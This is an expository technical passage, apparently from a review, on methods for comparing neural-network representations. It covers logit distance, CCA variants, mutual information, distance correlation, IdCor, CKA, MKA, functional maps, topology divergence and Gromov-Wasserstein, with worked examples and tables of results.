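d² = E‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

In the three-label example, the logit distance is √2 · log 19 ≈ 4.2 and stays the same when the two small probabilities shrink together.

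A small logit distance does guarantee a nearly linear relation. If both models have m coordinates in the last hidden layer, then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of their m main directions. For m = 10, d² = 1 and μ = 2, the mean canonical correlation must be at least 0.95. If μ is only 0.05, the bound is −1 and guarantees nothing. Two models can therefore have similar logits but still differ in directions that barely affect them.

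The KL divergence gives a guarantee only if every label always has at least some minimum probability τ. In that case,

d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) · KL

The guarantee is useless in practice for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million.

The researchers tested the two measures in distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. Some students were trained to minimise the KL divergence to the teacher's probabilities, and others to minimise the squared logit distance. Each bird image in the table belongs to one of 33 classes and has one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour. Attribute accuracy measures how well a linear classifier can predict the attribute from the student's last hidden layer.

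| Data | Student minimises | Label accuracy (%) | Attribute accuracy (%) | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 7 classes | KL divergence | 99.9 | – | 0.58 |
| Artificial, 7 classes | logit distance | 99.9 | – | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0 | – | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | logit distance | 49.3 | – | 0.76 |
| Birds | KL divergence | 93 | 6 | 0.42 |
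| Birds | logit distance | 92 | 72 | 0.99 |

The bird results are the most informative because they connect a low canonical correlation to a practical loss. Attribute accuracy was 92 per cent for the teachers but 6 per cent for the KL students, close to the 3 per cent expected from guessing. The students still predicted the labels slightly better than their teachers did.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of unlikely labels. On the artificial data and the birds, the students trained on logits also ended with a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so part of their advantage may come from easier optimisation. The researchers also warn that a teacher's logits for unlikely labels may be mostly noise, which a student would copy.

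Canonical-correlation analysis (CCA) can give a perfect score to two models that make very different predictions. If we reverse the sign of every output vector g(y) but keep the hidden vectors, CCA still gives a score of 1 for both the hidden vectors and the output vectors, even though each input's most likely label becomes its least likely one. To avoid this problem, Nielsen and colleagues defined a dissimilarity measure that uses the output vectors to determine the linear map between the hidden vectors. The measure is zero only if the two models give the same probabilities, and it is small whenever their logit distance is small.

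### Applying CCA in small neighbourhoods

When the relation between two representations is curved, CCA can still work on small pieces, as it did on the quarter circle in the double-angle example. Yair and Talmon (2016) developed this idea in *Local Canonical Correlation Analysis for Nonlinear Common Variables Discovery* for two sensors that observe the same hidden variables z through different nonlinear functions and also pick up their own separate disturbances.

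Their method applies CCA around each point to find the directions that both sensors share. These directions define a matrix A, which depends on the location and gives the distance between two hidden states from one sensor's readings xᵢ and xⱼ:

‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² ≈ (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀA(xᵢ − xⱼ)

The matrix is evaluated at the midpoint between the two readings, and the error is of the order of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖⁴. Halving the separation cuts the error to about a sixteenth, but the squared distance only to a quarter. A second method, diffusion maps, then combines the short distances into one set of coordinates for all the data. In simulations, the two methods together recovered the common variables even when the observations were only weakly related to the system, while a kernel version of CCA failed.

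For a hidden layer with hundreds of coordinates, local CCA would need a very large amount of data, because every neighbourhood would have to contain many more inputs than the layer has coordinates. High local scores are also weaker evidence than a high score for the whole set, since any smooth invertible map is approximately linear over a small enough region. In the double-angle example, CCA would find a nearly perfect match on every short arc, even though Y maps opposite points of the circle to the same point.

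## How flexible can a nonlinear alignment be before it finds agreement everywhere?

Linear alignment misses nonlinear relations. We can capture these by computing nonlinear functions of each representation and correlating the results, but the more functions we allow, the weaker a high score is as evidence of similarity. With enough functions, any two representations agree perfectly on the inputs used for fitting, even if one is random.

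### Adding nonlinear features

In the double-angle example, with X = (cos t, sin t) and Y = (cos 2t, sin 2t), both canonical correlations were 0. Suppose we add x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂ to X as new columns. Because cos 2t = x₁² − x₂² and sin 2t = 2x₁x₂, weighted sums of the new columns reproduce Y exactly, and both canonical correlations rise to 1.

Mapping Y back to X fails because Y is the same for opposite angles, while cos t and sin t change sign. No function of Y therefore correlates with either coordinate of X. Testing both directions shows that Y has lost information.

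The twisted Gaussian needs far more features. At twist strength c = 1, adding all squares, cubes and products up to degree 3 raises the canonical correlations only from 0.2 to 0.32. To exceed 0.95, we need all terms up to degree 35, which makes 665 columns. With 1,000 inputs, 665 columns explain on average 665/999, or 67 per cent, of the variance of an unrelated list. So the features that reveal a strong twist can also produce a high score by chance.

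### Kernel CCA

Kernel canonical-correlation analysis avoids writing out the features. With the common Gaussian kernel, it works as follows:

1. Compute an n × n table K_X with entries exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2σ²)). An entry is near 1 if inputs i and j are close together in X and near 0 if they are far apart. The width σ determines what counts as close. Compute K_Y from Y in the same way.
2. Centre both tables so that every row and column sums to zero.
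3. Apply ordinary CCA to K_X and K_Y instead of X and Y.

A weighted sum of K_X's columns gives the values of a smooth function at the n inputs. Up to a constant, this function is a sum of bumps, one centred on each input.

As Karakasis and Saad (2026) explain in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, the uncentred Gaussian table is invertible whenever the n vectors are distinct. After centring, its columns still span every list of n numbers that sums to zero. Without a further restriction, functions of X and functions of Y can therefore both produce any such list, so every canonical correlation is 1, even if the rows of Y are shuffled. Linear CCA has this problem only when a layer has nearly as many coordinates as there are inputs, but a Gaussian kernel has it for layers of any width.

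The usual remedy is a penalty on functions that vary sharply. For weights a and b, the score becomes

aᵀK_X K_Y b / √(aᵀ(K_X² + λK_X)a · bᵀ(K_Y² + λK_Y)b)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Akaho, who proposed this form in 2001, included the penalty to avoid overfitting and chose its strength by hand in the simulations of *A kernel method for canonical correlation analysis*.

The score then depends heavily on σ and λ. If σ is very small, each bump covers only its own input, and the score is 1/(1 + λ) for any data, or 0.91 when λ = 0.1. If σ is very large, the functions become nearly linear, and for a fixed λ the method approaches one that maximises covariance instead of correlation. Karakasis and Saad conclude that a score is informative only when compared with the score for unrelated data under the same settings.

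*A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods* (2017) recommends choosing σ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the functions on some inputs and tests them on others. Under some regularity conditions, the fitted functions provably converge to the best ones for the whole population as the number of inputs n grows, provided λ shrinks towards zero more slowly than n^(−1/3).

### Deep CCA

Deep CCA, introduced in 2013, trains one neural network on X and another on Y to maximise the canonical correlations between their outputs. The networks learn their features from the data, so an analyst doesn't have to choose a kernel in advance. They can also process a new input without comparing it with every training input.

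Each output must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training inputs. This rules out constant outputs, but not the other trivial solutions that Karakasis and Saad describe. If each network has one output and there are n training inputs, both networks can map the first input to √(n/2), the second to −√(n/2) and all the others to 0. Their outputs then have a correlation of 1 but contain almost no information about the data. Networks that are flexible enough can learn this solution however the rows are paired.

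One variant of deep CCA adds decoders that must rebuild each original vector from the network's output. This prevents the networks from mapping most inputs to 0, but they can still memorise an arbitrary code for each pair. The variant gave the best results on most tasks in a comparison of feature-learning methods, so deep CCA can be useful when a separate task tests the features. But its correlation on the training inputs is not, by itself, evidence that the two original representations agree.

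### Shared information is not shared layout

More data can prevent overfitting, but it cannot help a measure that is unchanged by every invertible map to distinguish representations that give each input a different vector. Suppose two representations each give the same n inputs distinct vectors. Matching each input's vector in one to its vector in the other defines an invertible map on these points, and in two or more dimensions a smooth invertible map can extend it to the whole space. The measure must therefore treat a representation that groups dogs with dogs exactly like one that scatters them at random.

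Mutual information is the standard measure of this kind. It is defined as

I(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where the entropy H measures uncertainty. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely images and each of two networks gives every image its own vector. All three entropies are 10 bits, so the mutual information is also 10 bits, the highest possible value.

This would be true even if one network were untrained. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different hidden vectors. Mutual information therefore cannot distinguish a trained layer from a random one, even though a simple classifier might read the object's class easily from the trained layer and hardly at all from the random one.

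Maximising correlation over all possible functions has a different weakness, because a maximum of 1 shows that two models have something in common but not how much. If they share only whether a photograph was taken indoors, a function that outputs 1 for indoor photographs and 0 for the rest still gives a correlation of 1.

### Distance correlation

Some measures detect nonlinear dependence without ignoring all geometry. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007) introduced distance correlation in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*. To compute it, we list the Euclidean distances between all pairs of inputs in X and centre this table so that its rows and columns sum to zero, which gives a table A. The same steps for Y give B. The squared distance correlation is

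ΣAₖₗBₖₗ / √(ΣAₖₗ² · ΣBₖₗ²)

Population distance correlation is zero only if X and Y are independent. It is about 0.45 in the double-angle example, so it detects the dependence that linear CCA misses. Sample distance correlation equals 1 only if Y is a shifted, rotated or reflected, and uniformly scaled copy of X. An uneven stretch can therefore lower it, even though it doesn't affect CCA.

Two variables can be strongly dependent even when their distance correlation is near zero. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (Basile, Acevedo and colleagues, 2025) reports a distance correlation of only 0.02 between the horizontal and vertical coordinates of points along a spiral.

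### Counting shared dimensions

Basile and colleagues wanted a measure that would give a high score in such cases. Mutual information is difficult to estimate in high dimensions, so they replaced entropy with intrinsic dimension (Id), the number of coordinates needed to describe the manifold on which the data lie:

IdCor = (d_X + d_Y − d_XY) / max(d_X, d_Y)

Here d_X and d_Y are the intrinsic dimensions of X and Y, and d_XY is the intrinsic dimension of the combined table, which puts their rows side by side. If X and Y are independent, d_XY = d_X + d_Y and the score is 0. In the double-angle example, X, Y and the combined table all lie on closed curves of dimension 1, so the score is (1 + 1 − 1)/1 = 1. The measure detects that X and Y are related, but it doesn't detect that Y has lost information.

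The table gives average results on artificial data with 5,000 points. The linear measure is R² for the first three rows and CCA for the last two.

| Data | Linear measure | Distance correlation | IdCor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two independent variables | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Spiral | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Four variables each, two of them related | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
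| Four variables each, all related | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

Basile and colleagues reported 0.94 for the spiral in their 2024 preprint. The last two rows show how much the measure depends on the estimate of dimension. With exact dimensions, the scores would be 0.5 and 1. The estimator uses the ratio between each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. A different estimator gave 0.27 and 0.38 on the same kind of data.

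Noise also affects the score. If Y is a copy of X with slight independent noise added to every coordinate, the combined data fill all the dimensions at a small enough scale, so the exact score is 0. In practice, the estimate depends on whether neighbouring points are farther apart than the noise. When Basile and colleagues added noise to the fully related variables, the method detected the relation until the noise was about as large as the signal.

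They also compared five image encoders and five text encoders on news pictures and their captions. IdCor averaged 0.66 over pairs of different models, while distance correlation and three other measures averaged 0.25 to 0.29. The other measures were high only between encoders of the same type, but IdCor was also high between image and text encoders.

The score of 0.66 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Randomly shuffling ImageNet representations still gave an average IdCor of 0.17 over nine models, and 0.39 for one of them. The paper therefore tests whether the combined dimension is lower than in 100 shuffled versions. A lower dimension is good evidence that the two representations depend on each other, but the test doesn't measure how strongly.

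"Intrinsic Dimension Correlation: Uncovering Nonlinear Connections in Multimodal Representations" interprets the gap between IdCor and the other measures as a sign of highly nonlinear relations. But it also cites studies in which a linear map between image and text spaces was enough for classification. Both can be true if the directions that matter for the task are linearly related and the rest are not.

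In another experiment, Basile and colleagues passed images of handwritten digits through 15 layers with random weights and compared the output with the original images. As they made the layers more nonlinear, IdCor stayed above 0.75, while the other measures fell below 0.5. The researchers acknowledge that this insensitivity makes IdCor less informative about geometry.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

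Interpretability researchers face the same trade-off when they ask whether a network implements a particular algorithm. A common test, the interchange intervention, works as follows:

1. Run the network on two inputs and apply an invertible alignment map φ to both hidden vectors.
2. Choose the coordinates of φ's output that are supposed to represent one variable of the algorithm, and copy their values from the second input to the first.
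3. Undo φ, let the network finish its calculation and record the output.
4. Check whether the algorithm gives the same output when its variable is exchanged in the same way.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct outputs. Researchers usually restrict the alignment map φ to rotations and reflections. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, then for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some φ matches them perfectly. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can lead to every output, and that the network has enough units to represent the algorithm's variables.

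They then tested whether such maps can be learned, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Each text named two people and ended with one giving something to the other, and the model had to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appeared. With a neural network as φ, the accuracy was 100 per cent even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A linear φ came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model.

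These scores came from sentences that φ had not seen during training, so an ordinary held-out test did not expose the problem. But the training and test sentences shared names. When the two sets used different names, the match failed for a 410-million-parameter model with random weights. For the trained version, the nonlinear map still matched perfectly and the linear map did fairly well. This follow-up covers one model and one task, but it suggests that test inputs should differ from the training inputs in ways that defeat memorisation.

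Training may also fail to find a map that exists. In a task of judging whether pairs of vectors are equal, Sutter and colleagues tried to match a small network to an implausible algorithm that stores the first vector. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. The map φ could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but it could not fit a training set of 1.28 million. Limiting φ's capacity can therefore prevent some false matches, but the result then depends on how large a φ the analyst chose.

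### Stating which differences count

Every comparison in this section requires a decision about which differences to ignore. The table assumes enough data and exact estimates.

| Measure | Differences it ignores | Meaning of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling | the representations differ only in these ways |
| Linear CCA | shifts and invertible linear maps | the narrower representation is a linear function of the other |
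| Kernel or deep CCA on new inputs | depends on the kernel or network | the fitted functions agree |
| IdCor | smooth invertible maps | both representations and the combined table have the same dimension |
| Mutual information, normalised | all invertible maps | each representation determines the other |

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* makes this decision explicit for distances. The analyst chooses a group of distance-preserving transformations, such as reorderings or rotations, and finds the transformation in that group that brings Y closest to X. The remaining distance is zero exactly when some transformation in the group turns Y into X.

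An analyst using a nonlinear map should limit its flexibility before looking at the results, fit it on some inputs and score it on others. As with linear CCA, shuffling the rows gives the score expected by chance. Repeating the procedure with an untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the inputs and the map rather than from training.

A held-out test can show that a map generalises, but not that it is the right kind of map. A network that learned to undo the twist of the Gaussian would also succeed on new inputs. That success matters for deciding whether two models contain the same information, but the canonical correlations of 0.2 are more relevant to whether the same linear classifier could work on both after a linear change of coordinates.

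## Which methods compare whole sets of representations, and what do they miss?

We can compare whole sets of vectors without fitting a flexible nonlinear map. One approach is to rotate one representation onto the other and measure the remaining mismatch. Another is to compare the relations among inputs within each representation, such as dot products, distances or neighbours. Most of these methods require knowing which vectors in the two sets come from the same input. Methods that don't use this pairing can give a perfect score even when the two representations assign different vectors to nearly every input.

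Several examples below reuse the earlier models A, B and C, which each represent a dog, a cat, a car and a truck. B's arrangement of the four objects is similar to A's, and C's is the same as B's but with the cat and truck swapped.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains between two paired tables after the best rotation or reflection:

1. Centre both tables. If their widths differ, add columns of zeros to the narrower one.
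2. Compute the singular values s₁, s₂, … of XᵀY.
3. The smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖² over all orthogonal matrices Q is then ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …).

This distance depends on the overall scale of the tables. The angular version does not:

θ = arccos((s₁ + s₂ + …) / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖))

The angle is 24.5 degrees between A and B, 67.0 degrees between A and C, and 49.2 degrees between B and C. B and C contain the same points, but the pairing shows that two objects have swapped places.

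Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality. Suppose Q₁ is the best map from Y to X and Q₂ the best map from Z to Y. Then

d(X, Z) ≤ ‖X − ZQ₂Q₁‖ ≤ ‖X − YQ₁‖ + ‖YQ₁ − ZQ₂Q₁‖ = d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z)

The first step works because Q₂Q₁ is also an orthogonal map, and the last step works because Q₁ preserves lengths. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* shows that the same argument holds for any group of length-preserving maps. When researchers cluster many networks, the inequality guarantees that two networks close to a third are also close to each other.

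If we whiten both tables first, the cosine of the Procrustes angle equals the mean canonical correlation, so the arccosine of that mean is a proper distance.

In a convolutional layer, if every filter at every image position counts as a separate coordinate, a rotation can scramble the positions, so the distance ignores where in the image a feature appears. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* recommends rotating only the filters and keeping the positions fixed. The restricted distance also takes fewer inputs to estimate. In a test on CIFAR-10 networks, it settled sooner than the distance with unrestricted rotations, which was still rising at 10,000 images.

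The main weakness of Procrustes distance is that no rotation can undo a bend. That is why the distance between the flat sheet and the rolled one in the earlier example was at least 0.80 out of 1.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two labelled matrices of similarities between inputs:

1. Compute a matrix K whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of inputs i and j in X. Linear CKA uses the dot product. Compute L from Y in the same way.
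2. Centre both matrices so that every row and column sums to zero.
3. Compute ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² · ΣLᵢⱼ²).

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) points out. A cosine is appropriate here because both matrices have the same axes, one for each pair of inputs. For centred tables, linear CKA also equals

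‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between every unit of X and every unit of Y. Linear CKA is 0.94 for models A and B, and 0.17 for A and C.

Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling a representation leaves linear CKA unchanged, but stretching a single coordinate changes it. The arccosine of CKA satisfies the triangle inequality, but 1 − CKA does not.

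CKA can also be high for unrelated data. For two unrelated tables of normally distributed noise, each with n inputs and d coordinates, linear CKA averages about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, this is 0.09 for 100 coordinates and 0.5 for 1,000. Researchers have developed a version that removes this bias.

CKA can also use the same Gaussian kernel as kernel CCA. Kornblith and colleagues set its width σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so uniform scaling doesn't change the score. A small σ makes the comparison local, while a very large σ brings the score close to that of linear CKA.

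Local comparisons tend to need more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that scores for most versions of CKA stabilized with 10,000 ImageNet images, but a local version, which used a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.2, needed 30,000.

### What happens when one class moves away?

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that moving some of the points can sharply lower CKA even if a classifier's decisions stay the same. Suppose a fraction ρ of the points stays in place and all others move a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the altered representation approaches

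(ρ/(1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖²/E‖x‖²) · √D

Here m is the mean of the points that stay, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of the original centred vectors, and D is their effective number of dimensions. The limit is often low because nearly all the variance in the altered representation lies along one direction, which only separates the points that moved from those that stayed.

For example, take ten classes of equal size. All images in a class have the same vector, and all classes are equally far apart. Now move one class in a new direction, at right angles to all existing differences. A linear classifier that ignores this direction still classifies every image correctly, but the scores fall:

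| Distance moved, as a multiple of the gap between classes | Linear CKA | Cosine of the Procrustes angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| limit | 0.33 | 0.33 |

CKA falls faster because it weights high-variance directions more heavily. All canonical correlations stay at 1 because the altered vectors are still a linear function of the original ones.

Davari and colleagues found the same effect in a trained network. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier's last hidden layer representations of 10,000 training images and moved those of one class in a direction that didn't cross the class boundaries. CKA between the original and moved versions quickly fell to about 0, although one linear classifier was still more than 90 per cent accurate on both. In a separate test on two artificial clusters, CKA fell below 0.2 with a linear kernel and with wider Gaussian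 kernels. It was unaffected with a Gaussian kernel whose σ was 0.2 times the median distance, because the points in each cluster kept their neighbours.

A CKA of 0 is misleading if we want to know whether the same linear classifier works on both representations. But if we want to know whether inputs lie at similar distances from each other, the score should fall, because the moved class is farther from all the others. Someone who uses distance to detect unusual inputs, for example, would care about this change.

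CKA's sensitivity to outliers is harder to defend. Moving the representation of one image out of 10,000 far enough also brought the score close to zero, even though all distances among the other 9,999 stayed the same. The distance needed was large, but such outliers can arise without deliberate manipulation. Earlier work cited by Davari and colleagues traced the high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant images.

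The opposite error also occurs. Removing directions with little variance can make a probe much less accurate while barely changing CKA.

In another experiment, Davari and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs nearly the same. When they raised the CKA values between all layers, accuracy fell only from 85.9 to 85.5 per cent. They could also make the table of CKA values look like a Christmas tree or a sword. In the network with raised CKA values, the representations of a group of images from one class had moved far from the rest, much as in the theorem.

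This shows that someone can manipulate CKA, but not that ordinary training often distorts it. The researchers say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, and they recommend using several measures together.

### Manifold-approximated kernel alignment

Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, modified CKA so that it compares only neighbourhoods. Their measure, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), gives each input i a similarity to its k nearest neighbours:

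Kᵢⱼ = exp(−(d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − mᵢ)/σᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the distance from input i to its nearest neighbour. The similarity to all other inputs is zero. The scale σᵢ varies from input to input so that every row of K has the same sum, which limits the influence of an outlier. The rest of the calculation follows CKA, except that it centres only the rows.

In one test, Islam and colleagues compared 1,000 points on a Swiss roll with the matching points on an S-shaped curve. CKA with a Gaussian kernel of median width gave a low score, but gave higher scores when the S-curve was so distorted that its curve structure had disappeared. MKA and CKA with a narrow kernel both gave their highest scores to the undistorted S-curve. In a version of Davari's test with two clusters, MKA stayed high no matter how far apart the clusters moved.

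MKA achieves this stability by leaving out relations between distant points. Suppose two models contain the same ten tight classes, but trucks are next to cars in one model and next to cats in the other. As long as every image's k nearest neighbours belong to its own class, MKA gives a perfect score.

Islam and colleagues also ran a benchmark with six kinds of test, such as whether a measure can separate models trained with different shares of wrong labels. MKA had the best average rank for vision models, but ordinary CKA was clearly best for language models, so comparing neighbourhoods is not always an improvement. A simpler version of CKA that keeps only the nearest neighbours was often as good as MKA or better.

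### Latent functional maps

Fumero and colleagues also start from neighbours but then compare the larger patterns that these neighbourhoods form. Their method, latent functional maps, works as follows:

1. Build a graph for each representation by linking every input to its nearest neighbours, typically 300 in a graph of a few thousand inputs. A table W holds the weight of each link, which depends on the distance.
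2. Compute the graph Laplacian, I − D^(−1/2)WD^(−1/2), where the diagonal matrix D holds the total weight of each input's links.
3. Keep the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, for example the first 50. Each eigenvector gives every input a number, and these numbers change slowly between neighbours. The first few typically separate large clusters, and later ones add finer detail.
4. Choose functions that should agree in both representations, such as the distance of every input from a known anchor input. Write each function as a weighted sum of eigenvectors, and collect the weights in F_X and F_Y.
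5. Find the matrix C that makes ‖CF_X − F_Y‖² small, with penalties that favour pairing patterns of similar smoothness.
6. Compute the score 1 − ‖off(CᵀC)‖²/‖CᵀC‖², where "off" keeps only the entries outside the diagonal.

If the map between the two data surfaces preserves distances along them, C is orthogonal, so CᵀC is the identity matrix and the score is 1. If C has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), CᵀC has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.25), and the score is 1 − 0.5/3.0625 ≈ 0.84.

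The score can be 1 even if C is not orthogonal, because CᵀC can still be diagonal. For example, C = diag(1, 0.1) scores 1, although only a tenth of the second pattern's strength carries over.

The score also depends on how many eigenvectors we keep. If all n inputs have known partners and we keep all n eigenvectors, C is a product of orthogonal matrices, so the score is 1 for any two representations, even if one is random. The measure is therefore informative only if we drop some eigenvectors, so that C can show when broad patterns in one graph correspond to fine ones in the other. The paper's proof that the measure obeys the triangle inequality assumes the full set, so it doesn't cover this case. Fumero and colleagues acknowledge that choosing how many eigenvectors to keep is an open problem.

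The new score did better in experiments than these examples might suggest. It was slightly more accurate than CKA at matching layers between ten CIFAR-10 networks. When the researchers repeated Davari's test, CKA fell as one class moved away, but the new score stayed high. They also used C to show where the two representations differed, and found that the distortion was concentrated in the class that had moved.

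The map C can also extend a few known pairs, called anchors, to many. Between FastText and Word2Vec word vectors, a rotation fitted using C and five anchors ranked the right word first almost every time (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.99). Fitting the rotation to the five anchors alone gave 0.01. The method was less successful for pictures of birds in different vision models, where five anchors gave 0.05. With 250 anchors, using C made almost no difference (0.34 compared with 0.33).

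### Representation topology divergence

Topology studies properties such as the number of separate pieces or holes in a shape. *Representation Topology Divergence* (Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues, 2022) uses topology to compare two sets of points. Its measure requires each point in one set to be paired with a point in the other.

Klabunde and colleagues describe how to calculate the divergence. The method first divides the distances between inputs in each representation by their 90th percentile. It then builds two graphs. The first links inputs that are closer than a threshold α in X, and the second links inputs that are closer than α in either X or Y. As α grows, separate clusters in each graph gradually join. The divergence adds up the ranges of α over which clusters are still separate in the first graph but already joined in the second. The default settings average this over ten random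 subsets of 500 inputs. Since swapping X and Y can change the result, the final measure uses both directions.

Without the scaling step, the clusters in model A of the four-object example join at distances of 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7. In B and C, they join at 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 9. The combined graph has a total of 7 for A and B, and 5 for A and C. Subtracting the combined total from each model's total gives divergences of 0 in one direction and 2 in the other for A and B, and 2 and 4 for A and C.

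Two layouts can differ even when the divergence between them is small. For example, one model might place three inputs at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, while another places them at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. The inputs join at a distance of 1 in both layouts, and the divergence without scaling is 0, although the outer inputs are twice as far apart on the line as in the triangle.

The measure also responds to changes that leave the topology intact. In the two-cluster test by Islam and colleagues, the measured agreement fell as the clusters moved apart, even though the number of clusters and their members stayed the same. This is probably because the measure depends on the distances at which clusters join, which change when the gap widens. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) adds that the divergence has no upper limit and depends on the number of inputs, which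 makes values from different studies hard to compare. The paper proposes a symmetric version and a normalised similarity score to solve these problems.

### Gromov-Wasserstein distance

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance needs no pairs. It searches for the matching between two sets of inputs that makes their internal distances agree best. If D holds the distances in X and D′ those in Y, it minimises

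Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

over all i, j, k and l. The entry Γᵢₖ is the share of input i in X that the matching assigns to input k in Y. With n inputs on each side, every row and column of Γ sums to 1/n. Since only internal distances count, rotations, shifts and differences in width have no effect.

A wrong matching can give the same perfect result as the right one, and the method then provides no way to distinguish them. Suppose two models both put a truck, a car, a cat and a dog at −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a line. Matching each object to itself gives a sum of zero, but so does swapping the truck with the dog and the car with the cat, because reversing the line preserves all six pairwise distances.

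Models B and C have the same problem without any symmetry. Their unique best matching wrongly pairs B's cat with C's truck and B's truck with C's cat. All distances agree under this matching, so the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is 0.

Finding the best matching is also difficult. Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* that the problem is NP-hard for finite sets, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Practical methods can get stuck in a matching that no small change improves, so researchers often start the search from many different matchings.

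*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) used this distance to compare 27 image models with human judgements of 1,854 objects. The judgements came from 4.7 million trials in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. The search matched objects without using their names, and the researchers then counted the correct matches. Guessing would match about 0.05 per cent of the objects correctly.

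Representational similarity analysis, which uses the known pairs, barely distinguished the types of model. It gave scores of around 0.4 for most models trained on labels and for contrastive models trained on unlabelled images, and around 0.5 for CLIP models, which learn from images and captions. The unpaired matching separated them much more clearly. Several CLIP models matched about 20 per cent of the objects, and one matched 26 per cent. Some models trained on labels matched about 10 per cent, but no model trained only on unlabelled images did better than chance.

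A high matching rate is strong evidence of shared fine detail, because the search found the pairs from distances alone, but a low rate is weaker evidence of a difference, since the search may have failed. For many models trained with labels or captions, the matching with the smallest distance was no better than chance, while another matching from the same 500 attempts got about 10 per cent right. Choosing that better matching required knowing the correct pairs. Even when matchings were chosen this way, the best model trained only on unlabelled images reached 1.5 per cent, so search failures probably don't explain the whole gap between the two kinds of model.

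### Identical distributions, different codes

The twisted Gaussian rotates each latent vector z by an angle of c|z|² without changing the distribution. Any method that compares only the distributions before and after the rotation therefore finds no difference. For example, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between them is 0.

Yet most inputs have different vectors in the two models. With c = 1, an input at (1.77, 0) in one model is at (−1.77, 0) in the other, because the twist rotates it by 1.77² radians, which is about π, or half a circle. Paired methods detect this difference, with a Procrustes angle whose cosine is 0.2 and a linear CKA of 0.04.

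Detecting the difference requires knowing which inputs correspond, and Maiorca bases a family of alignment methods on this correspondence. Even when unpaired matching works, as it did for Jha and colleagues with text embeddings, someone has to check the result on known pairs.

The table shows which question each method answers.

| Method | Needs pairs? | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
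| Procrustes distance | yes | How far apart are matching inputs after the best rotation? | agreement hidden by bending or uneven stretching |
| Linear CKA | yes | Do the same pairs of inputs have high dot products? | differences in directions with little variance |
| CKA with a narrow kernel, MKA | yes | Do inputs have the same close neighbours? | the arrangement of distant clusters |
| Latent functional maps | a few pairs or shared labels | Do broad patterns in one neighbour graph carry over to the other? | patterns outside the chosen eigenvectors |
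| Representation topology divergence | yes | Do the same inputs join into clusters at similar distances? | the layout of clusters that join at the same distances |
| Gromov-Wasserstein distance | no | Can any matching make the internal distances agree? | whether that matching pairs the right inputs |

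## How similar are trained networks locally and globally?

Researchers have applied these measures to hundreds of pairs of trained models. They mainly disagree about whether models become more alike as they get larger, and the answer depends on whether the measure compares neighbours or distances.

### The claim that models converge

Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their data and training objective. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their main measure, mutual nearest neighbours, works as follows:

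1. Run the same n inputs, or n pictures and their captions, through two models.
2. For each input, list its k nearest neighbours in each model.
3. Divide the number of inputs that appear in both lists by k.
4. Average the result over all n inputs.

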